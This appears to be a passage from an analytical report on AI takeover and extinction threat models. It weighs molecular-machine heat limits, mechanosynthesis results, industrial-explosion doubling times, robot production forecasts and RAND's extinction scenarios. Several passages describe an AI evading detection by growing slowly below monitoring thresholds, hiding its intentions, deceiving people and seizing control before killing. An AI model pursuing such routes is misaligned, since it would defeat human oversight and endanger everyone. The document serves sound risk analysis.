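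He estimated that machines carried by the wind from a single site would need about a month to cover the Earth, although releasing them at many sites would remove most of that delay. Drexler's designs also used more sulphur than living matter contains, and waiting for enough of it could make copying take up to 41 times as long.

Heat turned out to be a stricter limit. The machines release heat as they work, and the Earth can lose extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more of it into space. If the last doubling of the machines' total mass releases heat *E*, the shortest time it can take without pushing the surface above a temperature *T* is

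*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *S*),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, *σ* is a physical constant, and *S* is the power the Earth absorbs from the sun. Freitas's model starts at 281 kelvin, or about 8°C. At 285 kelvin the Earth radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts and absorbs 1.75 × 10¹⁷, so the machines can release about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times the power people use today. Freitas assumed that the chemistry would release 100 megajoules per kilogram. Multiplied by 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, that makes 5 × 10²³ joules, and dividing by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months.

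This is the source of his best-known result, that grey goo would need about 20 months if it was to warm the Earth by no more than 4°C. He chose 4°C as roughly the point at which climate monitoring would notice at once. Machines in more of a hurry would run hotter and give themselves away sooner. The times in this table are for the last doubling, converted from his figures in seconds:

| Warming | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
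|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 39°C | 6 to 7 weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |
| 92°C | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

The result depends most on how much energy the machines waste, which depends on their engineering. Drexler thought that almost reversible chemistry might one day cut the waste to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would put the limit at hours. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He expected early machines to be little more efficient than living things, which use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they take from the air.

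The 20-month figure is rough, even with the energy waste fixed. Freitas notes that the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as its last doubling, which would bring the total to more than three years. But he also counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, while expecting at most 23% of that matter to end up in machines. If only the finished machines required that much energy per kilogram, the process could be several times faster.

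In the case with 19°C of warming, people would get seven months' warning. That is how long the last 17 or so doublings take once heat starts to slow the machines, which happens when they weigh about 50 million tonnes in total, or 0.001% of all living matter. Freitas thought this gave defenders enough time, but he assumed they would have molecular machines as advanced as the ones they were fighting. In their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he and Ralph Merkle repeated that effective countermeasures should be feasible, but only after a significant effort to develop and deploy them. If an AI had the technology and nobody else did, the warning might be of little use.

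The heat limit also has little bearing on Yudkowsky's scenario, because killing people doesn't require converting every forest into machines. Building a million tonnes of machines at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release 10¹⁷ joules, which is less than the Earth absorbs from the sun in one second. Freitas also considered smaller populations. He calculated that if machines spread across the sea floor copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, instruments of the time could detect them once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total. But the instruments detect the rate at which the machines give off heat, so a population that took a thousand times as long to double, about 12 days, could grow a thousand times heavier before they detected it. The calculation is therefore good evidence against the rapid destruction of all life by machines that waste as much energy as known chemistry does, but much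 weaker evidence against a small stock that grows slowly and then acts suddenly.

### Attempts to build with single atoms

In 2000 Freitas and Merkle began the work that became the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group that had grown to 25 participants at 13 institutions by 2010. The group said it needed four capabilities: forming bonds on diamond by mechanical force, assembling the resulting parts under computer control, running millions of assembly lines in parallel, and designing the machines in software. It once expected to have the first three by 2023 and to see commercial nanofactories by 2030.

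It missed those dates by a wide margin, but it was very small. It valued its members' donated time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. It had hoped for between $1 million and $5 million. Its slow progress is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded programme could have done.

Most of its early work was simulation. In 2004 David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle modelled a tool tip made of diamond-like cages, with two germanium or silicon atoms holding a pair of carbon atoms. The tool was supposed to press the pair onto a diamond surface and leave it there. Attaching the pair was easy because forming the new bonds released energy. The difficulty was pulling the tool away without the pair. Pulling harder could break bonds but could not control which ones broke, and lifting the pair off again took less energy than leaving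 it behind. The researchers disagreed with Smalley, but their simulations showed his sticky-finger problem. The germanium tip failed to deposit its carbon in four of five runs, and the silicon tip failed every time.

In a later and more detailed simulation, the germanium tip delivered its carbon every time. This is odd because the atoms always ended up in the higher-energy state, though their vibrations, which a simple comparison of energies leaves out, may help explain it. Nobody tested the tip on real diamond, so the disagreement remains. The 2004 work also found that two tips would fuse if they touched, and that a tip could pull hydrogen atoms off its neighbour. Either problem would be serious in a factory with millions of tips working side by side.

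Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the collaboration's only experimental team. He had criticised Drexler's ideas in a published debate but thought they deserved a test. He gave up on diamond after ten months, and his team never deposited carbon on it. To know whether a carbon pair has landed, an experimenter needs an image showing individual atoms on the surface, and only one group had ever made one of the diamond surface in question. The team switched to silicon, where they used a tip to operate a mechanical switch made of atoms.

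Researchers had spent years calculating reactions on a diamond surface that experimenters could hardly image. An AI that designed molecular machines by theory alone would risk the same kind of mistake. It might spot the problem sooner than the collaboration did, but only if someone had recorded how hard diamond is to image, or if the AI could try the experiment itself.

By the early 2010s this line of research had nearly stopped. It has since resumed at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, which has published papers co-written by Freitas and Merkle. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally makes an image by moving a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. In the company's version, a flat piece of silicon moves over tall molecules standing on a surface, and these molecules act as the tips. Each molecule can both image the silicon and react with it. The company makes the molecules by ordinary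 chemistry, so it knows their structure down to the atom. In 2025 its researchers reported pulling single hydrogen atoms off silicon in 27 of 28 attempts.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to add atoms, working at 4 kelvin on silicon covered with hydrogen. They first removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site, then stripped a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule that carried a pair of carbon atoms. With the voltage at zero, they brought the molecule and the site together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step, until the carbon pair moved to the site. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They placed nine pairs in an X and added second pairs to some already in place, making chains of four carbon atoms. The hardest step, completing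 a second chain next to the first, succeeded 84% of the time.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), reports using the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. The bond strengths suggest why. The carbon bonds almost equally strongly to the tool's germanium atom (5.21 electronvolts) and to the silicon surface (5.18), so either bond may break when the tool pulls away. Sometimes the surface gives way first and a silicon atom comes off with the tool. The researchers then built a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the strength of the tool's bond to the carbon it carries to 5.49 electronvolts, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

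These results support Drexler on the narrow point that he and Smalley disputed. Sticky fingers are a real difficulty, but chemists can design around it for at least a few reactions. *Mechanosynthesis* reaches the same conclusion and describes the remaining limits openly, although its readers have an obvious interest in the technology. The tools work one at a time and change with use, and the longest carbon chain has four atoms. All the results come from one company, and the article leaves open whether others can reproduce them. Mathieu Durand, the company's director of engineering, is also measured, calling the addition and modification of atoms in a controlled sequence an important challenge for the field in a conference abstract, *A Mechanosynthesis Platform for Atomically Precise Fabrication*.

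If each step succeeds 93% of the time, ten steps in a row succeed 48% of the time and a hundred less than 0.1%. To have an even chance of placing all 70 million atoms of Freitas's smallest machine without a fault, a builder could make no more than about one error per 100 million placements. Even a hundred successes in a hundred attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Speed is also a problem, because a single tool placing one atom a minute would need 133 years to finish the machine.

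Physics does not fix either figure. A builder who inspects the work can repair it, as Blue and colleagues did when they removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface. Some designs may tolerate faults, and millions of tools could work at once if somebody found a way to make them and keep them apart. A capable AI could help with all of this by proposing tools, reading images and running the equipment, and AI systems already direct some laboratory work. But an AI would be starting from chains of four carbon atoms, and the Ottawa results give no reason to think that the remaining steps would take only weeks.

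### What bacteria prove

Yudkowsky's AI starts with proteins, as Drexler also once expected to, rather than with a microscope. Proteins already build complicated things in water, so the failure with diamond and the success with silicon bear more on the machines at the end of Yudkowsky's scenario than on the route to them. But a protein is soft and the water around it constantly jostles it, while the tools that place carbon must stay steady to within a fraction of an atom's width. Protein machines would also do nothing to stop two tool tips from fusing.

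Defenders of the scenario argue that self-copying molecular machines are possible because bacteria are such machines. The fastest bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, and the smallest cells have roughly the same mass as the machine that Freitas imagined. Bacteria are made of common elements, need no factory, and evolved without a designer. An intelligent designer might combine the methods of biology with materials that no organism uses.

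This proves that self-copying at that scale is possible, but not that a machine could copy itself out of almost anything, as grey goo would have to. Freitas points out that the fastest-copying bacteria digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. If a single bacterium and its descendants doubled every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days unless shortages, waste and natural enemies stopped them. A designed organism might have no natural enemies, but it would still face shortages. Bacteria are also no evidence about how long a new design takes, since evolution needed billions of years and an immense number of failures to produce today's bacteria.

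Another common reply is that a superintelligence wouldn't need diamond, because it could use something else, perhaps an engineered microbe or ordinary weapons. This reply is right that showing an AI could not build one kind of machine doesn't show that it could not kill people, and Yudkowsky never claimed that everything depended on this example.

Critics answer that losing the example should still reduce confidence somewhat, especially when its supporters chose it as their clearest case and repeated it for years. The right reduction depends on how much of the confidence came from that example. Suppose someone believes that an AI has ten independent routes to a sudden strike, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65%, and ruling one out lowers it only to 61%. Suppose instead that they give molecular machines a 50% chance and each of nine other routes 5%.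 The combined chance is about the same, 68%, but ruling out the machines lowers it to 37%. It should drop further if they judged the other nine routes the same way, because that method has proved too generous.

Some people expect a superintelligence to win without knowing how, much as they expect a chess program to beat them without knowing which moves it will play. The comparison assumes that winning positions exist and that the program has enough moves to reach one. Chess players know both from experience. For a sudden strike on the whole world, the best evidence of either would be a workable example, so people who make this argument still have a reason to care whether a proposed example works.

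If Moriarty's decision to give up on diamond made a sudden strike seem less likely, the encouraging results from Ottawa should make it seem more likely. The increase should be small, because nearly all the steps that would make the machines dangerous are still untried.

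## Models of how fast robots and factories could multiply

An AI system that could not build molecular machines might still multiply ordinary ones. Factories already make nearly every part of a robot. If robots could do all the work in those factories, and in the mines and power stations that supply them, the system could make more of itself without waiting for new workers to be raised and trained. How fast it doubled would matter a great deal for takeover. Whoever controlled a system that doubled every month could outbuild every opponent before they had time to respond, while a doubling time of ten years would give people decades to change course.

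### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides the growth into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. A worker might carry a phone so that an AI can watch the job through its camera and advise on each step, while other AI systems reorganise the factory. Forethought guesses that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. It adds another doubling from people who lose desk jobs and move to manual work. Multiplied together, these gains come to twelve, which it rounds to about ten. The doubling from extra workers looks weak, because twice as many people in the same factories will not make twice as much without more tools.

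This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin early, but it ends once people are working about as efficiently as they can. Then robots take over the physical work. Many kinds of machine, spread over many factories, would make the parts for more machines of every kind, so no single robot has to copy itself. The number of human workers would then no longer limit growth. In the final stage the machines become very small, because small things are quicker to build. That stage depends on the kind of technology that chemists in Ottawa have so far used to make chains of four carbon atoms.

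Forethought expects growth in robots and factories to start later and go more slowly than rapid improvement in AI software. A company that has trained a better AI can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them. Forethought also expects faster industrial growth to bring forward the date when AI systems could overthrow humanity, since many routes to takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

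### Two estimates of the first doubling

One way to estimate the doubling time is to compare the value of factories with the value they add each year. By Forethought's figures, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 to add $2.6 trillion of value. (The note has billions, an obvious slip that doesn't affect the ratio.) If all the added value took the form of new factories, doubling the existing stock would take 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years.

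The two-year estimate is slightly too long, because the new factories would begin producing before then. With continuous reinvestment, the stock grows at 2.6 / 5.4 = 0.48 a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.48 = 1.4 years. Forethought doesn't make this correction, but it expects AI management to cut the time by a factor of two to four, and concludes that the first doubling would take about a year or less. The estimate assumes that manufacturers can make whatever growth requires, but much of that $2.6 trillion is goods such as food and medicine, whose factories can't make machine tools.

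Forethought's other estimate treats a robot as an investment. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much, and good direction might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought then lengthens this five-month estimate. The $100,000 covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. For the number of robots to double in a year, the factories must double too, so the robots have to earn back the factories' cost ten times as fast. New factories also take one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require building them in weeks. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then cuts it by up to half,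 because AI would make the planning and design that humans now do much cheaper, which brings it down to about a year.

Forethought puts less weight on this method, and another reason to do so is that the $40,000 wage reflects how scarce workers are today. A hundred million robots would push the price of physical work far below that, so the time one robot takes to pay for itself is weak evidence of how fast a large population of them could double.

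The note's final estimate is roughly a year in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and Forethought says that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at times doubled about every two years.

### From five million robots to a billion

There were about 4.7 million industrial robots at work at the end of 2024. Getting from there to a billion takes log₂(1,000 / 4.7) = 7.7 doublings, and the time this needs depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

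| Doubling time | Years to reach a billion robots |
|---|---|
| Six years, the recent pace | 46 |
| Two years, as for solar panels | 15 |
| One year | 8 |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5 |

The last row accounts for robots getting cheaper to make. If each robot takes half as many resources, the same factories can produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In most industries for which Forethought found data, costs halve after one to ten doublings of production. Costs across the whole economy halve after three doublings, and Forethought expects robot costs to halve after one to five.

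This acceleration can't continue indefinitely. Each set of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the total of 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years never passes six, and the rule would produce infinitely many robots by the end of the sixth year. Forethought uses animals to estimate a lower limit on the doubling time. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Both have brains that direct fairly complicated behaviour, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots.

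Flies and rats prove that something with a brain can copy itself that fast, but they are poor evidence about factories. The estimate depends on which animal is chosen, since elephants need about ten years to double even in good conditions. Rats also eat complex molecules that other organisms have already made, while a machine economy would have to start from ore and sunlight. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, builds itself from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals and can double in two or three days, but it makes only more duckweed. An economy that needs furnaces, power lines and computer chips can grow no faster, in the long run, than the slowest part it can't do without.

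Forethought also checks whether robots could improve enough to reach such speeds before the Earth ran out of energy for them. It assumes that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 10¹⁶ watts, and that each would need 100 watts. That would power 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times the 100,000 or so humanoid robots built so far. With a middling learning curve, that much production would shorten the doubling time a thousandfold, to a few hours.

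Starting the count from humanoid robots makes this result look better than it should. Most of what has to multiply is ordinary equipment such as furnaces, cranes and power stations, which industry has long made in huge numbers. A count that starts from the whole economy has room for only about nine doublings, because 10¹⁶ watts is about 500 times the power people use today. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it would fall from a year to six or seven weeks. Forethought itself names other kinds of equipment as a big uncertainty, since any that improved slowly could hold back the rest.

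### What industry has to buy from itself

A factory can't double without more steel, electricity and machine tools, so a better estimate has to include the industries that supply them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does this using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder, who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, sets out the calculations in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work people now do, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

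The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. If *x* lists the yearly output of every industry, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *A* is the materials and services that each industry uses up, *D* the equipment it must replace, and *B* the stock of equipment it needs for each dollar of yearly output. The remaining output goes into new equipment, and *g* is the growth rate. In an invented example with only one industry, each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 70 cents' worth of equipment, a tenth of which wears out every year. That leaves 43 cents for new equipment, so the industry grows at 0.43 / 0.70 = 0.61 a year and doubles in 1.1 years. Binder gets the same rate for 398 real industries when labour costs nothing and plants keep their present hours.

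He then adds the costs that this leaves out. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years, with each row including the costs above it:

| Costs included | Present working hours | Day-and-night working |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and replacement of fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and installing | 1.5 | 1.2 |
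| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows in Binder's model. He assumes they cost $30,000 each, and they make up only about 1.4% of output in his fastest-growing economy. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy doubles in about two years at present working hours. But the cost of computing is quite uncertain. Binder bases it on Carlsmith's estimate of the processing power needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase tests only part of it.

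Energy matters more. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Leaving out mining costs and delays, an economy running day and night would double in 0.9 years on its present mix of fuels, 1.4 years on nuclear power, and 1.5 years on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and more storage would lengthen the solar doubling time.

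These speeds are for an economy already organised for growth, which no country has. Machinery is about 1% of US output today and would have to rise to 17%. Binder estimates that during the changeover, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. An AI that relied on this growth for a takeover could hide its intentions, but not construction on this scale.

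A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets production methods change and arrives at a doubling time of four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from dropping offices and other things that only human workers need, but more comes from using fewer machines and more labour. A 1947 steel mill had many more workers than a modern one and much less equipment per tonne of steel. Relying on so many workers became a disadvantage when labour was expensive, but it would help if robots were cheap. Binder calculates that US industry's maximum rate of reproducing itself has more than halved since 1947 because companies kept replacing workers with equipment.

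Binder expects much smaller gains from better management than Forethought does. A plant in the top tenth of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good plants and bad ones. If the gain from better management were 20% instead of 200%, Forethought's first stage would raise output about fivefold rather than tenfold.

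### A model in which physical capacity stays fixed

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reach a very different conclusion about what AI could do to output. They separate production into a physical part *P*, which needs bodies and machines on the spot, and an intelligence part *I*, which somebody could do remotely. Making dinner takes a cook and a recipe, and however good the recipe is, it won't cook the food. They combine the two parts in a standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

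*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is total output, *τ* is the weight of the physical part, and *ρ* describes how easily one part can replace the other. When *ρ* is negative, the two parts are complements, so a large amount of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

With equal weights and *ρ* = −1, the formula becomes *Y* = 2*PI* / (*P* + *I*), so output is 1 when both inputs are 1. If physical capacity stays at 1, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Output approaches 2 as intelligence grows without limit.

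The height of this ceiling depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The ceiling is *τ*^(1/*ρ*) times *P*. With Kording and Marinescu's starting values, a weight *τ* of 0.20 and an exponent *ρ* of −0.67, output could rise about 11-fold if both inputs start at 1. They also try exponents from −1 to −0.1, and over that range the ceiling rises from 5-fold to nearly ten million-fold. They borrow the exponent from studies of how manufacturers substitute machines for workers, and choose the weight to illustrate a pattern in wages. Their model therefore gives a good reason to expect some ceiling while physical capacity is fixed, but hardly any information about how high it is.

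Their historical evidence is also limited because it comes from technology much weaker than AI that could do every remote job. They cite computers and communications technology, which added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak, and a 2024 finding that people using generative AI reported saving about 5% of their time.

The disagreement with Binder and Forethought is about how fast *P* can grow. If *P* doubles every year, the formula's ceiling on output does too. Kording and Marinescu treat physical capacity as almost fixed compared with AI, because capital in the US economy grew by only 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024. Binder and Forethought assume that AI can run the machines that make machines, so physical capacity produces more of itself. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that this change alone would dramatically raise growth, whereas automating research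 without production might not.

The question is how soon robots can replace people in physical work, and at what cost. Kording and Marinescu cite a fall in the average price of an industrial robot from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, with the decline slowing. That is a halving roughly every 13 years, much slower than Forethought's guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. Binder suggests that AI could partly make up for this slow decline. Industrial arms have been strong and precise enough for decades, and much of the expense came from programming every movement in advance. An AI that could see and plan would remove most of that expense even if the arms got no cheaper.

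Automation might also stall when nearly complete, because the tasks that machines can't yet do limit the benefit from automating the rest. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which is marked as very preliminary, examines how these "weak links" could hold back growth. In an early version of its results, growth eventually explodes, but AI adds only about 4% to output by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

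Binder thinks a few missing tasks would matter less. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects somebody to have automated the remaining task by then. This assumes the freed workers can learn the job and live near enough to do it. It also means people would keep the power to strike throughout that growth.

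Other critics doubt the theory behind forecasts of explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises the models of innovation in several of these forecasts, although it too predicts that AI will sharply speed up technological progress. That criticism doesn't apply to Binder's calculation, which assumes no innovation once labour is automated. Vasco Grilo objected to Binder's analysis directly in his introduction to Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), writing that it shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. Binder accepts something close to this when he writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

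These models estimate how much an economy can produce. They don't put a limit on the damage an AI could do, because opening a dam or releasing a pathogen takes very little production. They apply to takeovers that need large amounts of equipment, either to win a war or to manage without people afterwards. A head start could matter a lot in a war. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years ahead of its rival would have four times the output.

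### Building sites and wartime factories

Most factories take one or two years to build. Tesla's plant in Shanghai took 168 days, which is close to the best anyone achieves. While a factory is going up, the steel and machinery in it produce nothing, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple model to show why this matters more as growth speeds up. If equipment could reproduce at a rate *a* with no delay, and new equipment starts work only after a delay *L*, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

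*g* = *a* e^(−*gL*).

With *a* = 0.8 a year, a six-month delay raises the doubling time from 10 months to 14. If better technology made the equipment ten times as productive, the doubling time would fall to one month without the delay, but only to three and a half months with it. Beyond that point, installing machines sooner shortens the doubling time much more than designing better ones.

Delays in construction and start-up are a more direct objection to doubling in days than any argument about rats. Robots could build around the clock, but concrete and furnace linings take time to harden, and a new chip plant needs a long period of adjustment before most of its chips work. An economy that doubled every week would need to get new equipment working within about a week, so it would have to do without most of the buildings and processes that industry uses now. Delays would slow an economy that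 doubled every year only moderately. Even if structures stood unfinished for an average of two years, Binder's economy would double in about a year and a half.

Converting existing factories is quicker than building new ones. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* describes how car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. The United States built about 26,000 aircraft in 1941 and about 96,000 in 1944, a doubling every 19 months. This rate, reached with human workers, supports the slower estimates for a modern economy under strong pressure to grow. But the country already had car plants, machine tools and unemployed people that it could put to new uses. Once a country has converted its factories, further growth depends on building more.

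80,000 Hours uses weight to estimate how many robots the car industry could make. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, with a total weight of about 135 billion kilograms. If half of that capacity could go into robots weighing 80 kilograms each, the industry could produce more than 800 million a year. Weight is a generous measure, though, because a humanoid robot needs dozens of precise motors, gears and sensors that a press for stamping car doors can't make.

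### Present shortages

Companies building data centres already have trouble getting power and chips. Memory chips became scarce in late 2025, after manufacturers moved production towards the kind that AI processors use, and a new memory plant takes years to build. Buyers of gas turbines and transformers face waits of several years. Binder leaves such waits out of his growth rates because they reflect the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to make a turbine. That is reasonable for an economy that has had time to build more turbine factories. In the first few years, however, waits like these would limit how much anyone could build, and robots would compete with data centres for the same chips and electricity.

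*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how shortages of this kind could also slow AI progress. In one scenario, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in about 12 years if computing power is unlimited. Burtsev then assumes that the more capable AI needs 100 times as much computing power, and that supply grows by about a quarter each year. If supply is eight times what is needed when AI reaches human level, the transition still takes about 12 years. If supply is only twice what is needed at that point, the transition takes about 16 years. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts.

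### How many robots by 2030

Bank of America forecast that companies would ship 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. But Tesla intended to make at least 50,000 in 2026, and Figure, another American company, thought it could make 100,000 by 2029.

Suppliers aren't ready for such numbers. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000, so the cheapest set now costs as much as Binder's whole robot. This is partly because orders are too small for suppliers to invest in dedicated production lines, and without those lines the robots stay too expensive to attract larger orders. Demand for a robot that could do most manual jobs would be enormous, so suppliers would probably invest quickly once one existed.

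In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that such a robot arrives within a few years. They estimate how many robots could be made based on the growth of comparable products, the time needed to build factories, and the supply of components. Summaries of their findings differ. One gives 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, or perhaps 10 million if everything goes well, while another gives 5 to 15 million after a sudden surge in demand. Going from 18,000 a year in 2025 to 3 million in 2030 would mean doubling production every eight months. That is faster than Binder's whole economy grows, but a new industry can grow this fast more easily because it can take parts, workers and factory space from much larger ones.

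Production on that path would leave the world with about 5 million humanoids at the end of 2030. Extending recent trends gives around 75 million by 2031, though growth from such a small base rarely keeps its pace. Working around the clock, 75 million robots would put in about as many hours as 300 million people on a 42-hour week. That is roughly 9% of the world's 3.5 billion or so workers, so an AI that needed physical work done on a large scale in 2031 would still have to get most of it from people.

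## Scenario studies: could AI reach everyone, and manage without them?

An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who did physical work for it. To cause human extinction and survive it, the AI would have to reach everyone, including submarine crews and villagers on remote islands, and then keep its own machines running without human help. No experiment can test either ability, so researchers rely on written scenarios.

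### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer explains the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They took nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which many people already consider existential dangers, and worked out how an AI might exploit each. They did not ask whether an AI would want to, and they counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

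They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's warheads, a little over 12,000, the team expects that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Attacks on the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

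The team could not dismiss pathogens. It judged that a combination of them could probably approach 100% lethality and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. By then it would be short of people to maintain its power supply and computers. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk.

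If an AI only sped up current climate change, people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although The Sociable notes that the report also finds AI's role in this unclear.

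The team looked for one clear counterexample and found two that it couldn't dismiss. It still describes extinction as very hard to bring about, because an AI would have to do four things: aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep going without human maintainers.

### What dispersal protects against

Suppose a weapon reaches a share *r* of the world's *N* people and kills a share *k* of those it reaches. The number of survivors is then

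*N*(1 − *rk*).

A pathogen that reached all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99% of them would leave 820,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The pathogen would have to kill 99.9999% of people to leave only 8,200.

A weapon that killed everyone it reached but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8.2 million alive. These survivors would tend to live near each other, in places the weapon had not reached, so they would have a better chance than the same number scattered at random. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, says that to cause extinction, a catastrophe must kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave the remainder unable to support themselves or have children. That might well be true of eight thousand survivors in groups of ten on different continents. RAND's report acknowledges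 that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that an attacker could combine several means, none of them sufficient alone.

Living far apart doesn't protect people from a change to something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere. Heat-trapping gases are therefore a more serious challenge to RAND's hypothesis than warheads. They would reach everyone, whereas the faster methods in RAND's three scenarios tend to miss some people. But making hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas would take a large industry and a long time, and it would be hard to hide because scientists monitor the air for such gases. An AI that already controlled the factories and the monitoring would have much less need to hide it.

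Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which is why the list of capabilities includes an intention to cause extinction. A large enough machine economy might be an exception. Releasing nuclear energy at a rate of 5 × 10¹⁶ watts would warm the Earth by about 19°C, according to Freitas's heat formula. An AI that kept building and didn't care about the temperature could make much of the planet unlivable without intending to. It would first have to be in a position where nobody could stop it.

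### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, centres its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), on that position. It argues that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about 0.01%, and was followed by the country's surrender. The group argues that an AI already in control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so the difficulty of killing everyone quickly would not matter.

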